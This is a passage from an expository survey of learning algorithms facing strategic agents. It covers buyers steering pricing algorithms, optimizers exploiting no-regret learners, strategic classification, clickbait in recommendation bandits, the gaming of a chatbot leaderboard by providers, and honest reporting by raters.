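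They propose strategic regret instead, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from an honest buyer. Here that price is 0.8, which would have earned 8.0 over the ten rounds. The seller earned 2.7, so the strategic regret is 8.0 − 2.7 = 5.3.

### When a seller can still learn

Amin and colleagues assume that the seller announces its algorithm and the buyer then picks the best strategy against it. The seller's only advantage is that it is more patient than the buyer. Advertisers often want to reach people soon after they have looked at a product, while the seller can wait for its money. The buyer's horizon, H, is the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all the rounds. If the buyer's discount factor is γ, H is about 1/(1 − γ) in a long game, or about 10 when γ is 0.9.

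If the buyer's value never changes, the seller can start at a price of 1 and lower it slightly after each refusal. For a game of a million rounds, the recommended step is about 0.1%. One more refusal then saves the buyer very little in later rounds, and an impatient buyer soon stops refusing. A buyer with a value of 0.8 accepts a price p once 0.8 − p exceeds γ(0.8 − 0.999p), which gives:

| Buyer's discount factor | Horizon H | Price at which the buyer starts accepting |
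|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.40 |

In general, the strategic regret of this method grows no faster than H√T, where T is the number of rounds.

If the buyer's value varies at random, the seller can work in phases, testing each price for many rounds and then charging the most profitable one until the phase ends. The buyer has no reason to lie after the tests, because the seller ignores responses from that period when setting later prices. A buyer who lies during the tests gives up many good purchases before getting a lower price. Longer tests make the seller's estimates more accurate and increase what the buyer loses by lying.

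Amin and colleagues also prove that no pricing algorithm can guarantee low regret unless the buyer is impatient. For every algorithm, there is a buyer against whom strategic regret is at least H/12. If the buyer cares as much about the last round as the first, H equals T, and the seller loses at least a twelfth of a unit per round on average, however long the game lasts. The seller could still learn what the buyer is willing to pay by charging random prices, since the buyer would have no reason to refuse a good one. But once the seller starts using what it has learned to set prices, the buyer has a reason to lie by refusing good prices.

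*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) proves a related result, the No Learning Theorem. It applies to a seller who sells repeatedly to one buyer, whose value for the item is fixed, and who knows only how likely each possible value is. No pricing policy that depends on the buyer's past responses earns more on average than charging the best single-round price every time. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that price is 0.5, which earns 0.25 per round on average. The seller learns from a purchase at 0.5 that the buyer would pay at least that much, but a policy of raising the price afterwards would earn no more.

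### What every no-regret learner concedes

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) extend the question from pricing to games in general. They study a no-regret learner playing against an "optimizer" who plans ahead, and prove that the optimizer can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against any such learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant.

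The optimizer plays a fixed random mix of actions, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Every other response then lowers the learner's expected payoff by at least some fixed amount, so a learner with low total regret can't choose such responses often.

Suppose the viewer in the first section's game with a video service is a no-regret learner. The service floods her page on a random 49% of visits. Liking freely earns her 0.51 per visit on average, and holding back earns her 0.49. If her regret over a million visits is at most 1,000, she can hold back on at most 1,000/0.02 = 50,000 of them. The service therefore averages at least 2.39 per visit, close to its Stackelberg value of 2.5. She earns about half of what she would in the Nash equilibrium.

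### Exploiting a learner that follows past averages

Some learners let the optimizer earn more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the optimizer picks the row and the learner picks the column. Each cell lists the optimizer's payoff first. This table uses 0.1 where their version has a very small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
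| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer's Stackelberg value is 0. The optimizer gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays.

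Now suppose that the learner always picks the column with the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

| Rounds | Optimizer | Learner | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

Mid is the learner's best choice from round 501 onwards. But Mid would have lost 500 in the first half, and its total payoff returns to zero only in the last round. Right's total is zero throughout, so the learner prefers Right for 450 rounds, and the optimizer collects 2 in each of them.

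A learner that follows its totals this rigidly isn't no-regret in every game, but the same plan works against some algorithms that are. Deng and colleagues prove that it works against every "mean-based" algorithm, meaning one that rarely picks an action whose past total is well below the best. Multiplicative weights, one of the most common no-regret algorithms, is mean-based.

### Why low swap regret prevents this

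In the example, the learner's ordinary regret is zero because it earned 0 overall and no single column would have earned more. Its swap regret is 450 because playing Mid would have earned 1 more in each of the 450 rounds it played Right.

Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg value per round against a learner whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, low swap regret means Right was nearly the best response to the optimizer's average play in those rounds. The optimizer could have done about as well by committing to that average and letting the learner respond, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same holds for the learner's other actions, and so for the whole game.

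The example needs three columns because with two actions, low ordinary regret implies low swap regret, which limits what the optimizer can gain. A learner with two actions can only switch everything to the first, switch everything to the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two switches, and low ordinary regret means neither of those is large. In a zero-sum game, low ordinary regret is enough with any number of actions, because it guarantees the learner nearly its equilibrium payoff and the optimizer can win only what the learner loses.

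Low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient for limiting an optimizer to roughly its Stackelberg value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if an algorithm has swap regret of R on any record of play, there is a game in which an optimizer can earn R/2 more than its total Stackelberg value. This game may be unlike any the learner meets in practice, since the optimizer has 1,024 actions when the algorithm has ten.

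This kind of protection slows learning. With N actions and T rounds, standard bounds on ordinary regret grow with √(T log N), while the bound for a well-known swap-regret algorithm grows with √(TN log N), which is ten times as large when there are 100 actions.

It is also harder to limit what others can gain by steering the learner when the learner has private information, such as a bidder whose value changes from one auction to the next. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each value is not enough. A stronger condition works, but with N possible bids and C possible values, the size of the problem for their algorithm grows with N^C, so ten bids and six values give a million combinations.

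Low swap regret does not help the seller in the pricing example. Against a buyer who accepts only 0.3, a price of 0.3 is the best response, and replacing it with 0.7 would have earned nothing. The buyer gets its Stackelberg value, which here is most of what the item is worth.

### How hard the best exploitation is to find

Computing how to gain the most from a learner can be hard for an optimizer. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, every efficient algorithm playing against multiplicative weights will in some games fall short of the best possible payoff by an amount proportional to the length of play. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem, in which every road has length 1 or 2, into a game against such a learner.

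The result offers the learner little protection. It concerns the worst case among games with many actions, and Assos and colleagues list earlier work that found efficient plans for auctions, contracts and games with two actions per player. An optimizer can also do a lot of damage without the best plan, as in the example above, where it switches only once, halfway through.

The optimizer may also not know what the learner wants. Against some mean-based learners, finding a strategy close to the Stackelberg one then takes a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the optimizer's number of actions. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an optimizer that gets outside help, such as a simulator of the learner or a prediction of its payoffs. The paper proves that a sufficiently accurate simulator makes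 the number of rounds manageable.

An inaccurate prediction of the learner's payoffs can turn the optimizer's gain into a loss. In one example, the optimizer's best commitment is to play its first action two thirds of the time, which earns it 1/3 per round. If a slightly wrong prediction leads it to play that action 70% of the time, it still earns 0.30. But if an error of similar size in the other direction leads it to play that action only 65% of the time, the learner switches to its other action and the optimizer loses 3.5 per round.

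In a game this small, the optimizer can test the advice by trying mixes on either side of it. Handina and colleagues prove that in some larger games, checking the advice takes as much interaction as finding a good strategy without it. They also prove that no method can guarantee, in every game and against every no-regret learner, both nearly the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and low regret when it is bad.

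Low swap regret limits what an optimizer can eventually gain from the learner, but it also makes that amount easier to find. An optimizer can get close to its Stackelberg value fairly quickly against any learner with low swap regret, whereas the exponential search applies to certain mean-based algorithms. I would still choose low swap regret for a long interaction, because the search stops being difficult once the optimizer has a good simulator.

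### Using feedback later

In the pricing example, the seller can protect itself against the buyer by delaying its price cut. Suppose it keeps asking 0.7 for D more rounds after a refusal and only then drops to 0.3. Refusing still costs the buyer 0.1 immediately, but the savings are now worth only 0.4γ^(D+1)/(1 − γ). If the buyer's γ is 0.9, a delay of 35 rounds is enough to make refusing unprofitable. If γ is 0.99, the seller needs a delay of almost 600 rounds.

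*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) generalises this calculation. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the learner waits D rounds before using any feedback, a counterpart with discount factor γ will never give up more than γ^D/(1 − γ) in a round to influence the learner. When γ is 0.9 and D is 100, this limit is less than 0.0003. The counterpart may still tell small lies, so the learner also needs an algorithm that tolerates small errors.

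The simplest way to add a delay is to run D copies of the learner in rotation, each using only its own rounds. This can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues found that processing feedback in batches adds much less regret for some problems. In pricing with random values, their regret bound grows with √T + H, where T is the number of rounds and H is the horizon. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds and a horizon of 100 give 1,100, compared with 100,000 if the two terms were multiplied.

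*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) extends the approach to agents who have private information and whose actions the learner can't see. During the delay, the learner either repeats its current rule or uses one that doesn't depend on the agent's reports. Its regret still grows at a rate close to √T, even though the agent's patience is unknown.

Delay has two drawbacks that better algorithms can't remove. It fails against a counterpart that doesn't discount the future, as the lower bound of H/12 implies. It also slows the learner's response to genuine changes. If the buyer's value really fell below 0.7, a seller with a delay of 600 rounds would make no sales until the delay ended.

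### Commitment, and learning from many sources

Buyers have no reason to steer a seller that commits to a fixed price. At a price of 0.7, the seller earns the full 7.0 from the buyer in the example. But it earns nothing from a buyer who values the item at 0.6, and it can't lower the price without breaking the commitment. The commitment also works only if the buyer believes it, as in the first section's game.

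A learner can keep learning if no source's feedback affects what that source gets later. Amin and colleagues note that buyers have nothing to gain from lying if each one appears only once and the seller sets prices from earlier buyers' responses. If buyers return, the seller can set each one's price from the others' responses. Some auction designs limit each bidder's influence with techniques from differential privacy, which add random noise so that no single person's data changes the result much.

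This works less well when the sources know one another. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) studies a seller who sets personal prices for buyers linked in a social network. Because the buyers manipulate what the seller sees, learning about earlier buyers may not help the seller infer what later buyers want.

Buyers who appear only once can affect what a learner learns, even if none of them is trying to. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, analyses a retailer whose algorithm learns by trial and error whether to offer good or poor customer service. Each customer has a faulty product and chooses between a repair and a return. In one state of the market, the retailer's payoffs match those of the video service in the first section's table, with good service in place of the mixed page. The retailer earns 2 from good service and a repair, and 1 from poor service and a return.

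If customers can see the algorithm's past results, they can predict which service it will offer, and they start to ignore imperfect signs of the actual quality. Once they expect poor service, they return the product, so the algorithm earns 0 when it tries good service and can settle permanently on poor service. If customers can't see past results, they pay more attention to signs of current quality, and the algorithm learns to offer good service. Customers also gain in this example, earning 3 instead of 1. When customers can see the action itself before choosing, as with a posted price, the algorithm learns the best action to commit to whether or not they can see past results.

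Secrecy helps Waizmann's retailer because its customers have no chance to experiment, whereas a repeat buyer can refuse a few offers and see how the price changes.

| Defence | What it limits | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-swap-regret algorithm | Gains from changing behaviour over time | Slower learning, especially with many actions | A counterpart that commits to a fixed policy |
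| Delayed feedback | Short-term sacrifices for later gain | Slow response to honest changes | Very patient counterparts |
| Commitment | All steering, if the other side believes it | The learner can't use what it learns | Mistakes in the original choice |
| Many sources | What any one source can change | Less personal treatment | Groups that act together |

### Users who reason about one another or act together

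*Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) compares users who try to outsmart each other with users who coordinate. A level-1 user responds to the platform's current model. A level-2 user expects everyone else to be at level 1, predicts how the platform will retrain, and responds to the predicted model. Higher levels continue the pattern.

Predicting the next model gains level-2 users nothing in the long run. As the section on retraining explained, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. With level-2 users, it is multiplied by at most ρ², but the stable model is the same. If ρ is 0.5, the distance shrinks to at most a quarter of its size each round instead of a half. In simulations with credit data, retraining also converged faster when more of the loan applicants were level-2 thinkers. Each of them could predict the next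 model but made up too little of the data to change it.

A group that coordinates can change the learner's prediction. Suppose viewers would honestly give a new series 3 stars on average, but its fans want the service to predict 4. If half of the viewers give it 5 stars and the others give it 3, the fitted prediction is 4.

A plan can work less well when more people follow it than it was designed for. If everyone follows the plan designed for half of the viewers, the prediction is 5, higher than the fans wanted. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation in which a group of borrowers altered their data to move a lender's model towards a target. Strategies designed for 30%, 50% and 80% participation each worked best at about that level and did worse above it.

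The gain from coordination also depends on what the group wants. If users and platform have the same goal, selfish choices already serve everyone. If their goals are exactly opposed, the losses from moving the model cancel the gains. Coordination helps most when both sides care about the same predictions but want different values for them, as with the fans and the service. In a simulation with opposed goals, small groups did best because they could misreport a feature such as age without the model changing much in response. The simulations assume that participants stick to the plan, whereas real groups have to recruit members and keep them from defecting, although the ride-hailing drivers mentioned earlier managed to do so.

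### How steering shows in a log

In the pricing example, the log contains one refusal at 0.7 followed by nine purchases at 0.3. An honest buyer who values the item at 0.5 would leave the same log. The seller can distinguish a strategic buyer from an honest one only by observing the buyer in rounds where refusing brings no later benefit.

Some algorithms already include rounds in which a buyer's response does not affect later prices. When a seller works in phases, these are the rounds after the tests. Suppose one buyer accepts a price of 0.7 in 20% of the test rounds and 60% of the rounds after them. If the buyer's circumstances have not changed, the difference is a sign of steering. A seller that doesn't work in phases can give a random half of its buyers a longer delay before a refusal affects their price. If that group refuses less often, some of its earlier refusals were strategic. In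 both cases, the buyers have to know the rules, or they may go on refusing out of caution.

The same comparison works for what buyers report about themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes sellers who set prices from buyers' reported characteristics. Standard algorithms charge too little because buyers adjust their reports to the pricing rule, and collecting more data does not correct the error. The remedy is for sellers to ignore the reports when setting prices in some periods, so that buyers have no reason to distort them. *SALE* (2026) matches buyers who appear in both kinds of period and estimates the distortion from the change in their reports. This requires enough repeat buyers. According to the survey, the bound on regret doubles if only a quarter of buyers, rather than all of them, appear in both kinds of period.

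A team can also calculate ordinary regret and swap regret from the same log. A large gap, such as 0 versus 450 in the game with three columns, shows that the learner was exploitable, but a change unrelated to the learner could have produced the same record. To look for steering, the team can check whether the counterpart gave up payoff before the switch and gained afterwards, and whether its switches follow the learner's update schedule. Low swap regret doesn't rule out steering either, as the example of the buyer who accepts only 0.3 shows.

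When users coordinate, each account may look normal on its own. The team can look for many accounts that change their ratings of the same items at about the same time, then compare those ratings with what the accounts watched. Coordination can also leave a steady record, because retraining settles after a single round if everyone follows a fixed plan. But fans of a series may all start rating it highly because they liked the new episode, so a shared change is a reason to investigate before discarding anyone's feedback.

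## Scoring agents that try to raise their scores

Loan applicants can prepare for a bank's scoring model even if each applies only once and so cannot steer it through repeated play, as the buyer in the previous section steered the seller. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) gives the example of holding several credit cards, which can raise people's credit scores without making them more likely to repay. If enough applicants do this, the score stops predicting repayment, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

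### Failures with and without an adversary

Not all such failures involve cheating. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes five ways in which an agent that could have done well ends up with a bad result because of what other agents do:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Needs an adversary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not foresee | Two pricing programs on Amazon react to each other until a biology book costs tens of millions of dollars | No |
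| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend so much effort competing for grants that less research gets done | No |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent seeks out cases that the victim's model handles badly | A chess program picks the openings its opponent plays worst | Yes |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A seller posts fake reviews, or discourages unhappy customers from posting | Yes |
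| Goal co-option | An opponent tampers with the victim's reward, data or output | An attacker flips some of the labels in a training set | Yes |

Accidental and adversarial failures also need different remedies. Manheim notes that an agent can avoid some accidental failures by optimising less hard, for example by picking at random among its better options. This does not protect it from an opponent. Gaming a score usually counts as adversarial optimisation or spoofing, even though the applicant with the credit cards wants a loan and does not want to harm the bank.

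### Strategic classification and the cost of changing a feature

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school chose its pupils by the number of books at home, parents who knew this could buy books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game with two steps. The learner publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then reports the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c is the cost of changing x into y. Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a person who would otherwise be rejected changes features only if the cost is below 2. The learner wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

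Suppose, with invented numbers, that children from homes with at least 100 books do well. A book costs $2, and every family would spend up to $80, enough for 40 books, to get a child admitted.

| Books at home | Cut-off of 100 | Cut-off of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | Stays out | Stays out |
| 60 to 99 | Buys books and gets in | Stays out |
| 100 to 139 | Gets in | Buys books and gets in |
| 140 or more | Gets in | Gets in |

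Raising the cut-off by the 40 books that a family would buy makes every decision correct again. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues prove that a similar method works whenever the costs of changing features are "separable", which roughly means that each set of features has its own cost and people bear only the difference between the new cost and the old one. An applicant who would gain by switching to some accepted set of features would also gain by switching to the one with the lowest cost, so the learner only has to choose how high that lowest cost should be. It can find a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard.

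A model that ignores how people will respond to it can lose much of its accuracy. In an experiment on spam data in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), such a model's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people responded, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that correctly anticipated the response reached about 80%.

Even when a cut-off of 140 leads to correct decisions, a qualified family with 100 books has to spend $80 on books it doesn't want. The calculation also assumes that all families would spend the same amount. If richer families would spend $160, unqualified ones with 60 books could reach 140. No single cut-off would then be right for both richer and poorer families, because raising it to 180 would keep out the unqualified richer families but also exclude poorer families with 100 to 139 books, who are qualified.

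A learner that ignores people's responses may also never find the right rule. The halving algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, follows the majority, and crosses out every rule that a mistake proves wrong. With 100 candidates, one of them perfect, it would normally make at most six mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues show that it can err on every applicant if applicants respond to the rule. Suppose each candidate rule requires a different certificate, and a qualified applicant can earn any one of them. For each certificate, 99 of the 100 rules would reject its holder, so the majority accepts nobody. A qualified applicant therefore earns no certificate, and the learner wrongly rejects her. It can't cross out any rule, because under each one she would have earned the required certificate and been accepted.

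Keeping the scoring rule secret is an unreliable defence here too because, as Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues point out, rules can leak. Secrecy can also make the learner less accurate by making people's responses harder to predict. Ahmadi and colleagues found that a learner facing a worst-case sequence of applicants does better if it draws a rule at random and then shows it to the applicant. If applicants know only the probability of each rule, the learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants.

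### Gaming and real improvement

The cut-off of 140 is based on the assumption that extra books do nothing for the child. If they helped, a child whose family went from 60 books to 100 would deserve a place, but the school would turn that child away. Podimata's (2025) survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, separates causal features, which affect the outcome when changed, from proxies, which affect only the prediction. For example, paying off a debt makes a borrower more creditworthy, but changing the number of credit cards does not.

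Ordinary records can't show which kind a feature is, because both kinds may predict the outcome equally well before anyone games them. Podimata cites a finding by Miller and colleagues that designing a rule to encourage improvement and discourage gaming amounts to working out what causes the outcome. The school could do this by giving books to randomly chosen homes and checking whether the children's grades rise.

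Once the learner knows the causes, it can change the incentives by changing the weights in the score. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's coursework, and an hour of practising test tricks adds 3 points to the test. If both count equally, practising tricks raises the total score more. If coursework counts double, an hour of study adds 4 points to the total, while an hour of practising tricks still adds 3. The school may lose some accuracy if the test was the better predictor, but more of its students will study.

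It is often unknown how hard it is for people to change their features. In *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, Chen, Chen and Li (2024) train a model to predict which features people will report, given how the policy would treat each option open to them. This avoids having to assume how hard each change is. Their method is designed for cases in which people can change only a few features through real effort, such as a language score in the year they apply to college.

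### When only accepted applicants reveal their outcomes

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, combine this problem with gaming. (Researchers call such data "apple tasting" feedback, because you have to bite an apple to learn whether it is rotten.)

Suppose lending is profitable for true scores of 60 or more, and anyone can add up to 10 points without becoming a better borrower. The bank sets the cut-off at 70. An applicant with a true score of 64 will raise their score to exactly 70, while one with 85 has no reason to change theirs. The bank can therefore trust scores above 70, but an applicant with a score of exactly 70 could have a true score anywhere from 60 to 70.

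Harris and colleagues' main algorithm learns only from borrowers strictly above the cut-off. If the bank learned from everyone it accepted, borrowers with true scores of 65 would appear to have scores of 70, and the bank would underestimate how well borrowers with true scores of 70 repay. More data would not correct the estimate if a constant share of applicants kept changing their scores.

The regret of the algorithm that discards data grows with √T for T applicants, but the bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features the bank uses. The bank can instead lend to everyone for a while, when nobody has a reason to game the score, and then fix a rule. The regret of this method grows with T^(2/3). For a million applicants with two features and little ability to change them, the bounds are about 6,300 for the first method and 20,000 for the second, ignoring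 constants and logarithms. With ten features and much more scope for gaming, the first bound exceeds ten million, which makes it useless, while the second is 100,000.

The first method assumes that applicants raise their scores no more than they must. Some people will aim for 72 to be safe, and the bank would wrongly trust their scores. Harris and colleagues can allow for this if the overshoot is limited.

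### Clickbait

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option it chose. The standard theory treats the options as passive, like slot machines, but on a video service each option belongs to an uploader who wants clicks.

Suppose viewers click on video A 60% of the times they see it, and each click is worth 0.3 to the service. They click on video B 40% of the time, and each click is worth 0.8. Showing A is then worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 on average, and showing B is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A learner that counts clicks will choose A, although showing B is worth almost twice as much.

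Measuring what happens after the click corrects this choice, but uploaders can still exaggerate. In *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023), each uploader picks a click rate s through the title and thumbnail, and cannot change the value per click, μ. The service also loses trust when the click rate and the value differ, so one version of its payoff per showing is:

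sμ − λ(s − μ)²

With λ = 5, the service's payoff from a video is highest at a click rate of 1.1μ. For a video worth 0.8 per click, that rate is 0.88, which earns the service 0.672 per showing. Always showing the video with the highest payoff works badly, even if the service knows every click rate and value. The uploader of the best video can push its click rate to 1, which cuts the service's payoff to 0.6. If the next-best video is worth 0.7 per click, it earns the service at most 0.51 per showing, so the service keeps showing the video with the exaggerated click rate. Over a million showings, the service loses 72,000 compared with what it would earn at a click rate of 0.88.

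Kleine Buening and colleagues' learning rule, UCB-S, threatens to stop showing videos that exaggerate:

1. It estimates each video's click rate and value per click, with a margin of error that shrinks as data come in.
2. It shows the remaining video with the highest plausible value per click.
3. If a video's plausible click rates don't overlap with the rates the service would want for its plausible values, the service removes the video for good.
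4. If no videos remain, it picks among all of them at random.

Suppose a video is worth 0.5 per click and its uploader has pushed the click rate to 90%, when the service wants 55%. After 1,000 of a planned 50,000 showings, the lowest plausible click rate is 0.75. The plausible values per click run from 0.34 to 0.66, so the service would want a click rate between 0.38 and 0.72. The service removes the video because its plausible click rates are all above that range. It keeps a video at exactly the desired rate with a probability of at least 1 − 1/T², where T is the total number of showings.

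The guarantees hold in every Nash equilibrium among the uploaders. With K videos and T showings, the best video's click rate exceeds the desired rate by at most order √(K log T / T), which is about 0.03 for four videos and 50,000 showings, ignoring constants. Other videos can exaggerate more, because the service shows them less often and its margins of error for them are wider. The service's total regret grows no faster than √(KT log T), and no rule can do much better in general.

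In simulations, four uploaders with values from 0.675 to 0.75 adjusted their click rates over 20 periods of 50,000 showings. Under UCB-S, the best video's click rate ended up close to the desired rate, and the other uploaders exaggerated more the further their videos were from the best. Under a standard bandit algorithm, all four click rates stayed near 1. UCB-S did worse than the standard algorithm at first, because it removed so many videos that it often chose at random, but it later had much lower regret.

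The rule also removes videos whose titles attract too few clicks for their value. The service would eventually remove video B, which has a click rate of 40% and a value of 0.8, because the service wants a click rate of 88%. In theory its uploader would fix the title, but a real uploader may not know how. The threat of removal is also weak if a removed uploader can open another account. A service that adopts the rule would probably do better to hide a video until its uploader changes the title than to ban it permanently.

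### When manipulation runs out

Standard algorithms can cope if manipulation is expensive. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study options that can inflate their own results but have a limited total budget for doing so. A restaurant, for example, might give diners free dishes to get better ratings. They prove that three standard algorithms (UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling) have regret of at most the order of:

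max{B, K ln T}

B is the combined budget of all the options except the best, K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds.

The budget matters less as honest results accumulate. Suppose one restaurant is worth 8 points a visit and its rival is worth 10. The first restaurant adds a total of 100 points to its early ratings. After n visits, its average rating is 8 + 100/n, which falls to 10 at the fiftieth visit. Each of those 50 visits loses 2 points compared with the rival, so the total loss is 100 points, the same as the budget. In Feng and colleagues' simulations with options worth 5, 8 and 10, regret likewise rose roughly in line with the budget.

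A misleading thumbnail does not use up a budget in this way, because it can inflate a video's apparent value every time the video is shown. If it adds 0.2 each time, the total over a million showings is 200,000, and the bound allows a loss just as large. The result also assumes that nobody can lower the best option's ratings. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker who could lower them made standard algorithms fail with a budget that grew only with ln T.

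Options can also hurt the learner by holding back value. In *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017), each option chooses how much of its value to pass on. Suppose one contractor can produce work worth 1 and another 0.8. If they compete, the better one passes on slightly more than 0.8, wins almost all the work and keeps about 0.2 a round. If both pass on nothing, a standard algorithm hires them equally often, and they keep 0.5 and 0.4 a round on average. Braverman and colleagues prove that algorithms with low worst-case regret are vulnerable to this kind of collusion even when the options can see only who gets chosen. They don't show that collusion is the only equilibrium. They propose learning each contractor's value at the start, demanding 0.8 a round from the better one, and no longer hiring it if it ever delivers less.

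### Evidence from a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking people to compare answers from two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some providers could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4.

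Choosing the best of many noisy scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. In the Arena reply, the leaderboard's operators object to a related claim, that identical models had received substantially different scores. They point out that two such scores, 1069 and 1054, had overlapping margins of error of around 20 points or more. That is a fair answer about any two scores, but the same random error still biases the highest of 27 upward. The operators also argue that any provider may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that large laboratories naturally submit more.

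Providers can also train on the leaderboard's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain could be real improvement at the kinds of task people bring to the arena, but measuring how much would require testing the model on prompts from elsewhere. Anecdotal evidence suggests that leaderboard rank may not reflect usefulness outside the arena. The Decoder reports that one researcher found Claude 3.5 among the best models for everyday use, although it ranked much lower on the leaderboard.

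Several of the researchers have an interest in the rules because they work for Cohere, which enters its own models. Their central recommendations would still limit gaming by anyone, including Cohere. They want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time, and list all the models it removes. They counted 205 models removed without announcement, against 47 on the official list. They also ask it to remove models at equal rates across licence types, and to show users the pairs of models whose ranking is least certain. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised improvements, and its September policy (LMArena, 2025) limits the leaderboard to generally available models and records changes of method in a public log. Neither step alone prevents a provider from choosing its best private score.

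### Recognising gaming and choosing a response

People who game a cut-off often cluster just above it, like the applicants who score exactly 70. Students who study just enough to pass also cluster there, so the learner has to check outcomes too. If borrowers just above the cut-off repay less often than people with that score used to, gaming is the more likely explanation. Gaming is also likely on a video service if the click rate rises after a new thumbnail but the value per click does not, and on a leaderboard if a model's high score drops when new users vote on it or the prompts change.

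If the real outcome can be observed quickly, the natural first choice is to use a better measure. A video service can score videos by whether people keep watching after a click, which it can see within minutes. But uploaders will respond to the new measure too, perhaps by padding their videos, so the service has to keep comparing it with something they can't easily affect, such as a survey of randomly chosen viewers.

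Penalties suit cases where the learner can measure the exaggeration and the agent has future business to lose. UCB-S meets the first condition because it observes both clicks and what happens after them. The penalty should allow for measurement error, or it will fall on honest agents who were unlucky.

If outcomes take years or checking is expensive, the learner can audit a random sample. Suppose a false claim on a loan application is worth $1,000 to the applicant and an audit always detects it. With a fine of $10,000, the bank has to audit more than one application in ten to make lying unprofitable. If the bank can only refuse the loan, an applicant who can lie without effort or expense loses nothing if caught, so auditing a sample will deter almost nobody. The bank will still learn from the sample which features people are faking and by how much, which it needs to know to decide how far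 to move its cut-off.

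## Getting honest reports from people with a stake in the result

A rater's preference between two chatbot answers can't be checked against documents, as a bank can check a claim about income. She may misreport it to shape a model that she will use or that affects her work, or she may pick at random to finish sooner. These problems need different remedies. A test of effort won't detect a rater who reads every answer closely in order to steer the model, and a rule that removes the gain from lying doesn't give a rater who picks at random a reason to read the answers.

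### Averages and medians

Suppose three people decide how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 9, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own. If the developer averages honest reports, the result is 5. The first rater can move it to 4.33 by reporting 0. If the others also adjust their reports to move the average, they settle on reports of 0, 2 and 10, which average exactly 4. The second rater then gets her ideal setting, but none of the three reports matches the ideal of the rater who gave it.

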